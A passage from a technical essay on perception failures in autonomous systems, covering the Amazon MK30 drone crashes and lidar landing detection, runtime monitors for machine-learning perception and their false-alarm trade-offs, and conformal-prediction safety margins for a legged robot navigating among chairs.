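According to *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, RecallCheck's copy of the NTSB record for one of the drones, the agency gave the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. Bloomberg reviewed NTSB documents and reported that faulty lidar readings made the software register a landing. Neither account gives the false altitude.

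A lidar altimeter measures height by timing the echo of a laser pulse. From 66 metres up, the echo from the ground returns after 440 nanoseconds, and an echo from a raindrop one metre below the drone returns after about 7. The software has to identify which echo came from the ground. Raindrops reflect little light, but an echo weakens with the square of the distance, so by a rough estimate, a drop one metre away needs to reflect only about 1/4,000 as much light as the ground at 66 metres to produce an equally strong echo.

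Bloomberg reports that the update made the sensors more easily confused by rain, but does not say which part of the processing Amazon changed. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* describes the change as an increase in the sensors' sensitivity. If this means that the software began to accept weaker echoes, Amazon could have intended the change, for example, to help detect dark, wet asphalt, which reflects little light. It would also have let through more echoes from rain.

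Sources disagree about the role of rain. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*, which also relies on Bloomberg, says Amazon itself had linked the fault to light rain. The accounts may differ because the NTSB used observations from a weather station, which can miss a brief drizzle. The finding that the update caused the false altitude holds either way, but whether rain was involved affects which test would have revealed the fault beforehand.

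The false altitude was dangerous because the software responded by shutting off the motors, which in the air leaves a drone like this with no way to stay up. Shutting them off after landing is sensible, since spinning propellers can injure people, but the shutdown can wait while the software looks for other evidence that the drone has landed. Running the propellers for another second after a real landing has almost no downside, whereas in Tempe a one-second wait used up nearly all the room in which Uber's car could have braked.

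The altimeter's earlier readings can provide some of that evidence. If the measured height drops from 66 metres to zero within a tenth of a second, the drone would have to descend at 660 metres per second, which is impossible. The published accounts do not say whether the MK30 checked for such jumps.

### The landing switches that Amazon removed

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two metal prongs on its underside as well as a lidar. The prongs were *squat switches*, which are common in aircraft landing gear and are pushed in when the aircraft touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of these three sensors agreed. The table shows the result of that rule in several situations.

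| Situation | Sensors that indicate a landing | Result under the MK27 rule |
|---|---|---|
| On the pad, all sensors working | Lidar and both switches | The motors stop |
| On the pad, one switch stuck in the "out" position | Lidar and one switch | The motors stop |
| In the air, lidar misled by rain | Lidar only | The motors keep running |
| In the air, lidar misled, one switch stuck in the "in" position | Lidar and one switch | The motors stop and the drone falls |

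Suppose, with invented figures, that the lidar wrongly indicates a landing on one flight in 1,000, and each switch independently does so on one flight in 10,000. A drone that relied on the lidar alone would fall on one flight in 1,000. Under the two-of-three rule, it would fall on about one in 5 million. In weather that misleads the lidar on every flight, it would still fall on only about one in 5,000, because at least one switch would also have to indicate a landing wrongly.

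The switches add protection because they are physically independent of the lidar. They respond to force, and rain in a laser beam cannot push in a metal prong. A second lidar of the same type would add much less protection, since the same rain and faulty software could mislead both. Some warehouse robots apply the same principle by using a safety-rated laser scanner that can stop them regardless of what their camera software reports.

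Amazon rejects this explanation of the accident. Spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessor, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

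If Bloomberg's source described the rule correctly, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped an MK27's motors in flight. Amazon is right that nobody has tested an MK30 with squat switches under the same conditions, and switches can jam or break. Amazon's claim that the MK30 is safer overall could also be true, since other improvements could outweigh the loss of the switches.

Amazon may have had good reasons to remove the switches. It designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops packages from about 4 metres up, so it normally lands only at its base. Removing parts also saves weight and money. But the MK30 still has to detect a landing correctly at the end of every flight.

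A drone can use other sensors instead of a switch to tell whether it has landed. A hovering drone's propellers must carry its full weight, so high motor power is a sign that it is still in the air. An air-pressure sensor could also show that it is far above the pad. After the crashes, Amazon said it now used several sensor inputs to rule out accidents caused by a single wrong lidar reading. It declined to explain how, so outsiders cannot judge whether those inputs are independent of the lidar.

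Designers can also decide in advance when to stop relying on a sensor. *Preliminary Design of the Dragonfly Navigation Filter* (2023) describes navigation software for a NASA rotorcraft intended for Saturn's moon Titan. The software ignores the lidar below 15 metres because dust thrown up by the rotors could scatter its light. The lidar can halve the error in vertical speed during the final descent, but that error grows again once the software stops using it.

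### New terrain, new software

Ingenuity flew over terrain that its software's designers had not planned for. Amazon's MK30s were on their usual test range in Oregon, where light rain is common, but their software had changed. The update could have made previously harmless lidar echoes dangerous. The sensor data may not have changed, so a check that compared them with data from earlier flights might have found nothing unusual.

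After Amazon began drone deliveries near Phoenix, it found that desert dust could interfere with the drones' altitude readings in what it called "extremely rare cases". It paused all drone deliveries on 17 January 2025 to update the software and said that the December crashes were not the main reason. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, approved the changes in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

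In a statement quoted by Drone News Africa, Amazon argued that crashes are to be expected at a closed site where it tries to "push our aircraft past their limits". Finding a fault there is better than finding it above a customer's house. But Bloomberg describes a simulated delivery and a return to the pad in light rain at most, which doesn't sound like an extreme test.

An update needs testing across the whole operational design domain (ODD) because it can improve average performance while making performance in one condition much worse. Suppose the old software gave 10 false landing signals per million flights in both dry weather and rain. The new software gives 4 in dry weather and 100 in rain, and it rains on 5 per cent of flights. The average falls from 10 to 8.8, even though false signals in rain have become ten times as frequent.

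Testing each condition separately takes many flights. By the 3/n rule, Amazon would need about 3,000 flights in rain without a failure to show that the failure rate in rain is below one in 1,000. If it flew regardless of the weather and it rained on 5 per cent of flights, it would need 60,000 flights to get that many in rain.

Recorded data can reduce this burden. If a company stores the raw lidar echoes from earlier flights in rain, it can run them through each new version of the software and compare the calculated height with the known height. This works well for an altimeter because the error occurs before the drone's movement changes. Engineers can choose test conditions according to what the update affects, so a change to lidar processing should be tested in rain, fog and dust and over dark or wet surfaces. Until those tests are complete, the operator can keep the drones out of the untested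 weather, narrowing the ODD as Waymo did in 2026.

Another MK30 accident at Pendleton illustrates why conditions also need testing in combination. On 21 February 2025, Amazon tested the drone's emergency landing function with a cart in the delivery area and a second drone flying overhead. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. It landed, rose again without a command and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the accident to the MK30's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. It does not establish whether the perception component missed the cart, or detected it and the planner descended anyway.

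Investigators have not attributed the MK30's later accidents to perception. In October 2025, two of the drones hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. The factual record, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), contains no finding on whether their sensors detected the crane.

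## Detecting during operation that perception should not be trusted

Most perception errors are harder to spot than a faulty altimeter reading that shows a drone making an impossible jump in altitude. When a network wrongly labels a person on crutches as a pedestrian, the output looks like a correct one and often has a high probability. A runtime monitor, the separate component that raises an alarm when perception should not be trusted, therefore has to rely on indirect signs of error.

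Some monitors do not use the network. A factory robot can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser scanner detects, and stop if the obstacle is too close. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* why this rule is too crude for a driverless car. The car would have to stop for every object, including a moving vehicle for which it may only need to slow down slightly. A laser reading alone does not distinguish that vehicle from a pedestrian, for whom the car may need to stop fully.

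Other monitors examine the sensor data, the network's internal values or its output. A monitor of the output might raise an alarm when a person vanishes between one image and the next. Rahman and colleagues describe a robot whose software used earlier visits to predict how well its pedestrian detector would work at each place. The software let the robot drive itself only where the predicted performance was good enough.

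### Three scores and a threshold

A network that sorts images into classes produces one raw number for each class, z₁, z₂ and so on. A larger number means stronger evidence for that class. The simplest score converts the raw numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and takes the highest:

p_max = max_k e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A low value means that no class is a clear winner. But the probabilities add up to 1 even when the image shows something that belongs to none of the classes, and they depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. The *energy* score also reflects how large those numbers are:

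E = −log Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose the hospital robot's network produces the raw numbers 10, 6 and 5 for "pedestrian", "wheelchair" and "crutches" in one image, and 4, 0 and −1 in another. The highest probability is 97.6 per cent for both images, because the differences between the numbers are the same. The energy is about −10 for the first image and −4 for the second. The second image's higher energy indicates weaker evidence for every class, which is a reason for caution.

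The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the internal values that the network computes just before the raw numbers. Engineers call these values features, though they are not the image patches that Ingenuity tracked. For each class k, the engineers calculate the average μ_k of the features over the training images, and a covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features h, the distance to the nearest class is

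D = min_k √((h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k))

The matrix C⁻¹ scales each feature's deviation relative to how much that feature normally varies. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 gives a distance of 5 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second.

Each score can miss unusual images. A network can produce large raw outputs for such an image, which makes both the probability and the energy look normal. The features may also omit what makes the image unusual, because training mainly preserves information that helps separate the known classes.

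To turn a score into an alarm, engineers arrange it so that higher values are more suspicious (1 − p_max, E or D) and choose a threshold δ. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), which proposes a monitor for robots that a single network controls, defines the time of the alarm as the first moment t at which the score s_t exceeds δ. One way to choose δ is to score held-out images that the network labels correctly and take the value that 5 per cent of the scores exceed. A lower threshold detects more errors but raises more false alarms. Because a monitor that sounds constantly would detect every error, a useful test has to measure the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the delay together.

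### Errors or unfamiliarity

Researchers often test how well these scores separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, because a monitor is meant to keep wrong outputs from reaching the rest of the robot. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would stop a robot needlessly and let some errors through, as the examples of the pedestrian in the glare and the mislabelled crutch user showed. Errors are also easier to define than unfamiliarity, because anyone with labelled images can check whether an output is wrong.

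To measure the difference, the experiment paired each of three collections of small photographs with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or coarsely pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are subtle changes designed to make a network fail. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

Guérin and colleagues first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using the known origin of each image. In at least half of the 18 scenarios with new classes, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, even though these scenarios should suit it best because the network gets every image of a new class wrong. It missed more errors in the scenarios with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

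The share of errors that an unfamiliarity detector misses depends on how common unfamiliar images are. For example, a network that labels 94 per cent of familiar images correctly makes 106 errors in a test with 100 familiar images and 100 images of new classes. A perfect detector catches 100 of them, or 94 per cent. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, the network makes about seven errors per 100 images and the detector catches one, or 14 per cent. The 7 per cent figure therefore greatly understates the objection for a robot that spends most of its time in familiar corridors.

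Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the three scores above, and found that their ranking differed between the two tests. Outside-the-Box, which rejects images whose features fall outside the range of the training data, detected the largest share of errors, a strength that was not visible in the unfamiliarity test. They improved a simple version of this monitor by leaving out the training images that the network had labelled wrongly. It then detected 77 per cent of errors on average instead of 75, with almost no increase in false alarms.

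Unfamiliarity detection has the advantage of needing no labelled failures, which are rare and, on a robot, dangerous to produce. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots that handle objects. One of its two detectors measures the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, and neither needs examples of failure. The advantage is greatest after deployment. A robot in a new hospital has no labels for counting its errors, but its software can count the images that lie far from the training data.

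This reply is mostly about how to build a monitor, whereas Guérin and colleagues object to how researchers judge one. Developers can build a monitor without any examples of failures and still test it against labelled errors before deployment. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also adopts that test. But the labelled errors come only from scenes somebody thought to collect. A good result therefore does not establish that the monitor will detect errors in unseen scenes, where unfamiliarity may be the only warning available.

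*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Guérin co-wrote, gives unfamiliarity a limited role alongside other checks. It combines three monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain (ODD). The second compares four properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges, with those of the training images. The third checks the network's internal values for signs of an error after the network has run.

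These monitors detect different problems. Fog in the camera image does not change the aircraft's position, so the position check cannot detect it, but the image check might. Checks that run before the network also do not depend on it. However, false alarms add up. If the tests of the four image properties each flag a different 1 per cent of normal images, the image check as a whole rejects 4 per cent.

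### Learning from degraded road signs

Developers can also create the failures they need. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs. The network was 98 per cent accurate on clear images. The team made 25 versions of a 4,110-image test set by combining five levels of haze with five levels of blur, counting none as a level, which gave 102,750 images in total.

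They then measured the network's accuracy on each version and assigned the version to one of three operating modes.

| Accuracy of the sign reader | What the car should do | Versions of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70 per cent | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40 to 70 per cent | Limit its top speed, to gain time for more images | 7 |
| Below 40 per cent | Stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

A second network, the monitor, learned to assign individual images to these modes. During operation, it would receive the same camera images as the sign reader and would need no labels. It chose the right mode for 92 per cent of the test images. A program that always chose "drive normally" would have been right for 60 per cent.

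The test was fairly easy because the team shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets. The monitor had therefore trained on the same 25 combinations of haze and blur that appeared in the test, and probably on other versions of the same photographs. The artificial haze also covered each image evenly, whereas real fog thickens with distance. Vardal and colleagues present the work as a first demonstration and plan more realistic tests.

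The monitor also detects difficult conditions rather than individual errors. In a version of the test set where the sign reader misreads one sign in four, the monitor's correct output is still "drive normally". Guérin and colleagues would count each of those misread signs as an error the monitor missed. Detecting difficult conditions is still useful for choosing a speed, since haze usually lasts for more than one image.

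Vardal and colleagues warn that people could ignore a monitor or switch it off if it raises too many false alarms. They suggest having the monitor give a warning only after several high-risk images.

### Thirty false alarms a minute

Even a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent produces frequent false alarms, because a camera that takes 10 images a second produces 600 a minute. If the perception component handles all of them correctly, the monitor still raises 0.05 × 600 = 30 false alarms a minute, or one every two seconds. If a real failure occurs once in ten hours, the robot receives about 18,000 false alarms for every real failure. To have only one false alarm in ten hours, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of one in 360,000 images.

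Combining successive images can help a lot. The table is for a monitor that raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of good images and detects the failure in 80 per cent of bad ones, assuming that the images are independent.

| The robot responds to | Average time between false responses | Chance of detecting a failure within five images | Added delay, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single alarm | 2 seconds | Over 99.9 per cent | None |
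| Three alarms in a row | 14 minutes | 72 per cent | 0.2 seconds |
| Any three alarms in five images | 2.6 minutes | 94 per cent | 0.2 seconds |

Successive images are not independent, however. A reflection that causes a false alarm is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5 per cent but each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the 30 false alarms a minute arrive in about six bursts, roughly four of which last three images or more. Waiting for three alarms in a row therefore removes only about a third of the interruptions. Missed detections can also persist, so a monitor that misses a failure in one image may miss it in the next four.

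Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, provide evidence from simulated driving that a monitor's false-alarm rate can change from one set of drives to another, even within one simulator. Their monitor reads the messages that pass between the perception, prediction, planning and control parts of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. It estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds, 20 times a second. They chose a threshold that gave 5 per cent false alarms on one set of drives and tested it on another. On the simulated highway, their published counts imply a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent in the test.

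The results for whole drives follow from the same counts.

| Simulated test | Rule | Collisions detected | Safe drives with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, cars cutting in | One alarm | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway, cars cutting in | Three in a row | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 |
| Junction without protected turns | One alarm | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction without protected turns | Three in a row | 91 of 99 | 18 of 33 |

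Requiring three alarms in a row still left false alarms in 39 of the 50 safe highway drives, whereas it would have left them in roughly 7 if the false alarms had been independent. The rule worked better at the junction, but it missed seven more collisions there. It added only a tenth of a second of delay, because the monitor took 20 readings a second.

### Missed objects on real roads

When a detector misses a person altogether, a monitor has no label or probability to check. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) addresses this problem with lidar scans from real drives. Its monitor summarises the internal values of an object detector over four scans spanning 1.5 seconds, then estimates whether the detector has missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector had done so in 15 per cent of the test scans.

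To catch 95 per cent of the scans with a missed road user, the monitor had to flag 75.9 per cent of the good scans as well. When it used single scans instead of a history of scans, it had to flag 81.8 per cent of the good ones, so the history helped only a little. At the 95 per cent setting, about 18 per cent of alarms would be correct, barely more than if the monitor flagged scans at random. A higher threshold reduced false alarms to 23.9 per cent of good scans, but then the monitor caught only half of the bad ones.

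Simpler scores did worse. Ranking scans by how far their features were from those of good training scans put bad scans above good ones somewhat more often than chance. Ranking them by the detector's own confidence did so less often than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more that the detector recognises with high confidence.

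Some of these false alarms would matter less if the car responded gently, and some of the missed objects may not have required a response. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) ranks perception errors by their effect on driving, such as how hard a car would have to brake for an object it had missed. On two sets of real driving data, 65 to 93 per cent of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for critical errors. It would be more useful for a monitor to look only for critical errors, but not necessarily easier, because it would have far fewer examples to learn from.

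Another approach uses vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They have general knowledge that a road-user detector lacks, so they could in principle describe a blocked lane or a fallen cyclist without special training. The best figures for this approach come from robot manipulation tasks, such as closing a box, rather than driving. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a vision-language model, which checks whether the task is progressing, with a separate detector of erratic movement. Together they detected every failed run, with a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent.

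The 13 per cent figure is not comparable with 5 per cent per image because it counts whole runs. It means a false alarm in about one successful run in eight, while 5 per cent per image at 10 images a second would interrupt almost every run. The vision-language models performed much better with video than with a single image. Given one image at the end of the allotted time, a model would classify the run as a failure simply because the time was up. The models in the comparison included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so current ones may judge better, but they may be too slow for a moving car.

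### Time to act and something safe to do

An alarm improves safety only if the robot can still respond. A car travelling at 65 mph that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 75 metres to stop, or about 2.6 seconds of travel at its original speed. Firm but ordinary braking, at 3 metres per second squared, raises this to 5.3 seconds. If the car had to wait two seconds for a vision-language model to answer, it would travel another 58 metres before it began to react.

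In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the median warning came 4.2 seconds before a collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds before one at the junction. The highway figure is longer than the three-second window in which the monitor was supposed to predict a collision, so some of those early warnings may have been false alarms that happened to come before a crash. Yatbaz and colleagues also tested whether their monitor could predict a missed object half a second ahead. It did this about as well as it identified missed objects in the current scan, perhaps because the detector often still misses the same object half a second later.

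The response to an alarm has to be safe even though perception may be wrong. An alarm that perception has missed an object does not give the object's location, so the planner cannot steer the car around it. Slowing down is usually safer than a manoeuvre that requires a clear path, as Cruise's harmful attempt to pull over showed. Uber's one-second suppression of braking showed that waiting for confirmation also carries risk.

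A graded response can make an unreliable monitor useful. A car cannot make an emergency stop every two seconds, but it could slow slightly after a weak alarm and brake harder if the alarm persists. Slowing from 65 to 55 mph shortens the hard-braking distance from about 75 to 55 metres. The designers would still have to check how often the car slowed needlessly on an open road.

### When the monitor and the model fail together

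A monitor adds no protection in cases that both it and the perception component miss. One common monitor design is to run several detectors and raise an alarm when they disagree. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes road tests in which a person partly hid a stop sign. In the 25 mph test, the detection system showed an initial "consensus on non-detection", so an alarm that depends on disagreement would not have sounded, and the car ended up in an unsafe situation.

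A monitor that uses a different sensor and simpler software than the main model should be less likely to fail in the same situations. Its value can still change, however, because it depends on which mistakes the main model makes. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, while a monitor without machine learning used lidar to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The team saved five versions of the network during training, ran each through 2,400 test drives, and then replayed the drives with the monitor.

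The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had trained for longest.

| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76 per cent | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57 per cent | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75 per cent | 0.173 |
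| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60 per cent | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often with it. This can happen when training mostly removes mistakes that the monitor would have caught anyway, as it did in normal traffic. There, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per kilometre, while those it could not prevent stayed almost the same.

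The simulated car crashed every two to three and a half kilometres in normal traffic, so these percentages do not apply to a commercial robotaxi. The experiment also favoured the monitor. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of time steps, or about two to six times a minute, but these could not cause collisions because Terrosi and colleagues let it brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash. Even so, every version of the car was safer with the monitor than without it.

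Reusing a monitor's test results from an earlier version of the network can lead a developer to underestimate the crash rate. Multiplying the fifth version's crash rate by the share of crashes that the monitor had failed to prevent with the second version would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all the traffic conditions. The measured rate was 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues therefore call for testing the network and the monitor together after every change to the network.

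## A statistical guarantee for robot navigation, and what happens when the environment changes

A runtime monitor is designed to catch individual perception errors as they happen. Another approach is to accept that the detector will misplace obstacles and keep the robot far enough away from them that the errors do no harm. Engineers often choose this safety margin by judgement. *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) calculates it from measured errors using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set an error margin that is large enough in a guaranteed share of new cases, called the coverage rate.

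The robot has four legs and must cross a room full of chairs. A ready-made neural network called 3DETR receives a cloud of points from a depth camera and draws boxes around the obstacles. The method enlarges each box by the same distance q on every side, and the planner treats everything inside the enlarged boxes as occupied. Because the method changes only the boxes, developers can apply it to a network they did not train and cannot inspect.

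### How sample rooms determine the margin

Developers first collect N sample environments, in this case rooms, in which they know the true position of every obstacle. They give each room a score U, which is the smallest enlargement the boxes need to cover all visible parts of the obstacles from every viewpoint in a fixed set. If a box falls 20 centimetres short from one viewpoint and 50 centimetres short from another, and no other box falls short by more, the room's score is 50 centimetres. A score of zero or less means the boxes were already large enough.

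The developers then choose a tolerated failure rate ε and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The margin q is the score in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 rooms and a tolerance of 10 per cent, 101 × 0.9 is 90.9, so q is the 91st smallest score. If that score is 0.6 metres, a box around a chair half a metre wide grows to 1.7 metres.

The guarantee is that, for a new room from the same distribution as the sample,

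P(U_new ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε

This follows from counting. If nothing distinguishes the new room from the other 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than the 91st smallest sample score in 91 of the 101 cases, or 90.1 per cent. The 90th score would give 89.1 per cent, just short of the target. The argument does not depend on how good the network is, although a poor network gets larger boxes.

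The number of rooms limits how low the tolerance can be. With eight rooms and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the formula uses the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores, so the margin has to be infinite. For a tolerance of ε, developers need at least 1/ε − 1 rooms, which is 9 for 10 per cent, 99 for 1 per cent and 999,999 for one in a million.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 100 rooms that the developers might have collected, but they have only one. A set with too many easy rooms produces a margin that is too small. By the author's calculation, about one set in 100 would lead to a true failure rate above 18 per cent. To keep the failure rate within the tolerance with 99 per cent confidence, Mei and colleagues therefore choose a score higher in the ranking, which in the example is the 97th instead of the 91st.

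### Why the unit is a room and not an image

Images from one room show the same chairs in the same places, so they are no more independent than the successive camera images in the previous section. A few hundred rooms with a few hundred viewpoints each therefore do not allow a much lower tolerance, even though they yield over 100,000 images.

A success rate per image is also hard to turn into a success rate per run. If 1 per cent of images contain an error, errors are independent and a run uses 30 images, about 26 per cent of runs contain at least one error. If the errors all come from a few difficult rooms, the share of affected runs could be as low as 1 per cent. Scoring whole rooms avoids this conversion, because a room counts as a success only if the margin is large enough from every viewpoint.

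This definition also accounts for how the robot's path affects what it sees. If developers measured the network's errors along the robot's usual paths and enlarged the boxes accordingly, the robot would take wider detours and see the chairs from new angles, where the errors might be different. Mei and colleagues call this a closed-loop distribution shift. It is the feedback problem discussed in the first section, which Sinha and colleagues raised.

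Because each room's score comes from its worst viewpoint, the margin holds whichever route the planner chooses, as long as the route uses the same fixed set of positions and speeds that the developers used for scoring. (The paper gives the size of this set as 400 in one passage and 2,000 in another.) The drawback of using the worst viewpoint is a much larger margin. In the main simulation it was 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres for a margin based on the average error over rooms and viewpoints.

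### Finding a path between the enlarged boxes

With a margin of 0.75 metres, two chairs less than 1.5 metres apart leave no gap on the map. The robot can still get through many such gaps because its software combines successive views. Once any view shows that a spot lies outside the enlarged boxes, the map marks that spot as free permanently. If the margin is large enough for the room, no view can clear a spot where a visible obstacle stands, so the software can safely discard the extra space.

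The guarantee covers only obstacles the robot can see from a given viewpoint. The map therefore marks hidden areas as unknown, and the planner keeps the robot out of them. The planner also rejects any movement after which a collision would be unavoidable, such as approaching the edge of known free space too fast to stop.

When views are combined in this way and the margin is too small for the room, one bad view can remove a real obstacle from the map for the rest of the run. The map also keeps cleared space marked as free, even if a person later walks into it. Mei and colleagues limit their guarantee to stationary obstacles, so it would not cover the patients in the hospital corridor of the first section.

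### Simulated rooms

The simulated robot had to travel about 7 metres across a room of 8 by 8 metres, with one to five chairs placed at random. Its camera had a field of view of 70 degrees and a range of 1 to 5 metres. Mei and colleagues used 400 rooms to set the margin, with a tolerance of 15 per cent, and tested the robot in 100 new ones.

They compared their method with the unmodified detector, a detector given extra training on similar rooms, and the margin based on average error. With their method, the robot did not collide in any of the 100 rooms. In one set of results, it reached the goal in 90 rooms, and in 7 rooms its map showed part of an obstacle as free space at some point. A simpler rule, which enlarged a box more when the network was less confident about it, gave a smaller margin. With that rule, the robot reached the goal in 97 rooms, but its map had this error in 67 and it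 collided in 3.

The average-error margin gave much less stable results. With one setting of the planner, the robot had misdetections in 54 per cent of rooms and collisions in 14 per cent. With the same detector and margin, but ten times as much weight on getting closer to the goal, misdetections rose to 64 per cent while collisions fell to 2 per cent. A developer who had tested only the second setting might have concluded that the margin was nearly safe. With the worst-viewpoint margin, the robot had no collisions with either setting, and misdetections occurred in at most 2 per cent of rooms.

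A misdetection does not always lead to a collision, since the robot may never go near the spot wrongly marked as clear. This helps explain why the collision rate was so far below the tolerated 15 per cent. The robot had no collisions in 100 rooms, which by the 3/n rule from the section on drones suggests a true rate below about 3 per cent, but only for simulated rooms of this kind.

Developers can reduce the margin by training the network further, but they can't use the same rooms for training and for setting the margin. When 400 rooms were split evenly between the two, the margin was 0.64 metres and the robot reached the goal in 94 per cent of tests. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for setting the margin, the margin grew to 0.93 metres and the robot reached the goal in 76 per cent of tests.

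Boxes also waste space when objects stand at an angle. In rooms with rotated chairs, the box method needed a margin of 1.10 metres, and in one example the robot got stuck. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) introduced the box method in an earlier conference paper of the same name. The later version adds a network that estimates how far each point in the room is from the nearest surface. The software marks a point as occupied if this estimate is below a threshold, which the developers set by the same ranking procedure. The later version reached the goal more often and still had no collisions. The improvement is listed as 46 per cent in the paper's abstract and 40 per cent in its results.

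### Real rooms and a faster robot

The team then ran the box method on a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized, four-legged robot with a depth camera and all computing on board. The real rooms contained chairs that were not in the network's training or calibration data. Some chairs hid others, and some passages were about 1.8 metres wide, which left the planner only 0.4 metres of free space. The robot crossed each room once with the worst-viewpoint margin, now 0.73 metres, and once with the average-error margin of 0.02 metres.

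| Average speed | Rooms | Collisions with the worst-viewpoint margin | Collisions with the average-error margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 30 | 3 (10 per cent) | 15 (50 per cent) |
| 1.5 m/s | 15 | 3 (20 per cent) | 10 (67 per cent) |

The larger margin clearly helped at both speeds, but it is less certain whether the robot met its 15 per cent tolerance. It may have done so even at the higher speed, where the observed rate was 20 per cent, because a robot with a true collision rate of 15 per cent would have three or more collisions in 15 rooms about 40 per cent of the time. At the lower speed, it had three collisions in 30 rooms, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2 and 27 per cent, so the true rate could still be above the tolerance.

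In the slower test, the average-error margin led to a misdetection in every room. The larger margin reduced misdetections by 93.3 per cent, to two rooms in 30. Since the robot collided in three rooms with the larger margin, at least one collision must have had another cause, such as an error in the robot's movement or in its estimate of its own position. Conformal prediction as used here covers only perception. The guarantee that correct boxes lead to a safe run assumes that the planner always keeps the robot in the free space and that the robot's position is known exactly. In the faster test, the team did not record the chairs' true positions because doing so slowed the robot down, so it is impossible to tell how many of those collisions were caused by perception errors.

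Speed also affected how often the robot reached the goal. At 1.5 metres per second, it did so in 8 of 15 rooms with the larger margin and in 5 with the smaller one. In four rooms the robot avoided a collision but was too cautious to reach the goal, which is usually acceptable for a robot that can stand still.

The real rooms also differed from the rooms used to set the margin, which were simulated and held one to five chairs. The real rooms held four to eight chairs in the slower test and six in the faster one. Mei and colleagues used depth images because these differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. This makes it plausible that the margin carries over to real rooms, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to rooms from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

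### When one room in ten is of a new kind

The guarantee depends on new rooms being *exchangeable* with the sample, which means that the order in which the rooms appear carries no information. In a non-stationary environment this is false by definition. Suppose that a hospital refurbishes some of its rooms, so that one in ten is now of a kind missing from the sample. The margin still fails in at most 10 per cent of the old rooms. In the worst case it fails in all the new ones, and the overall failure rate is

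0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

or 19 per cent. If half the rooms are new, the worst case is 55 per cent.

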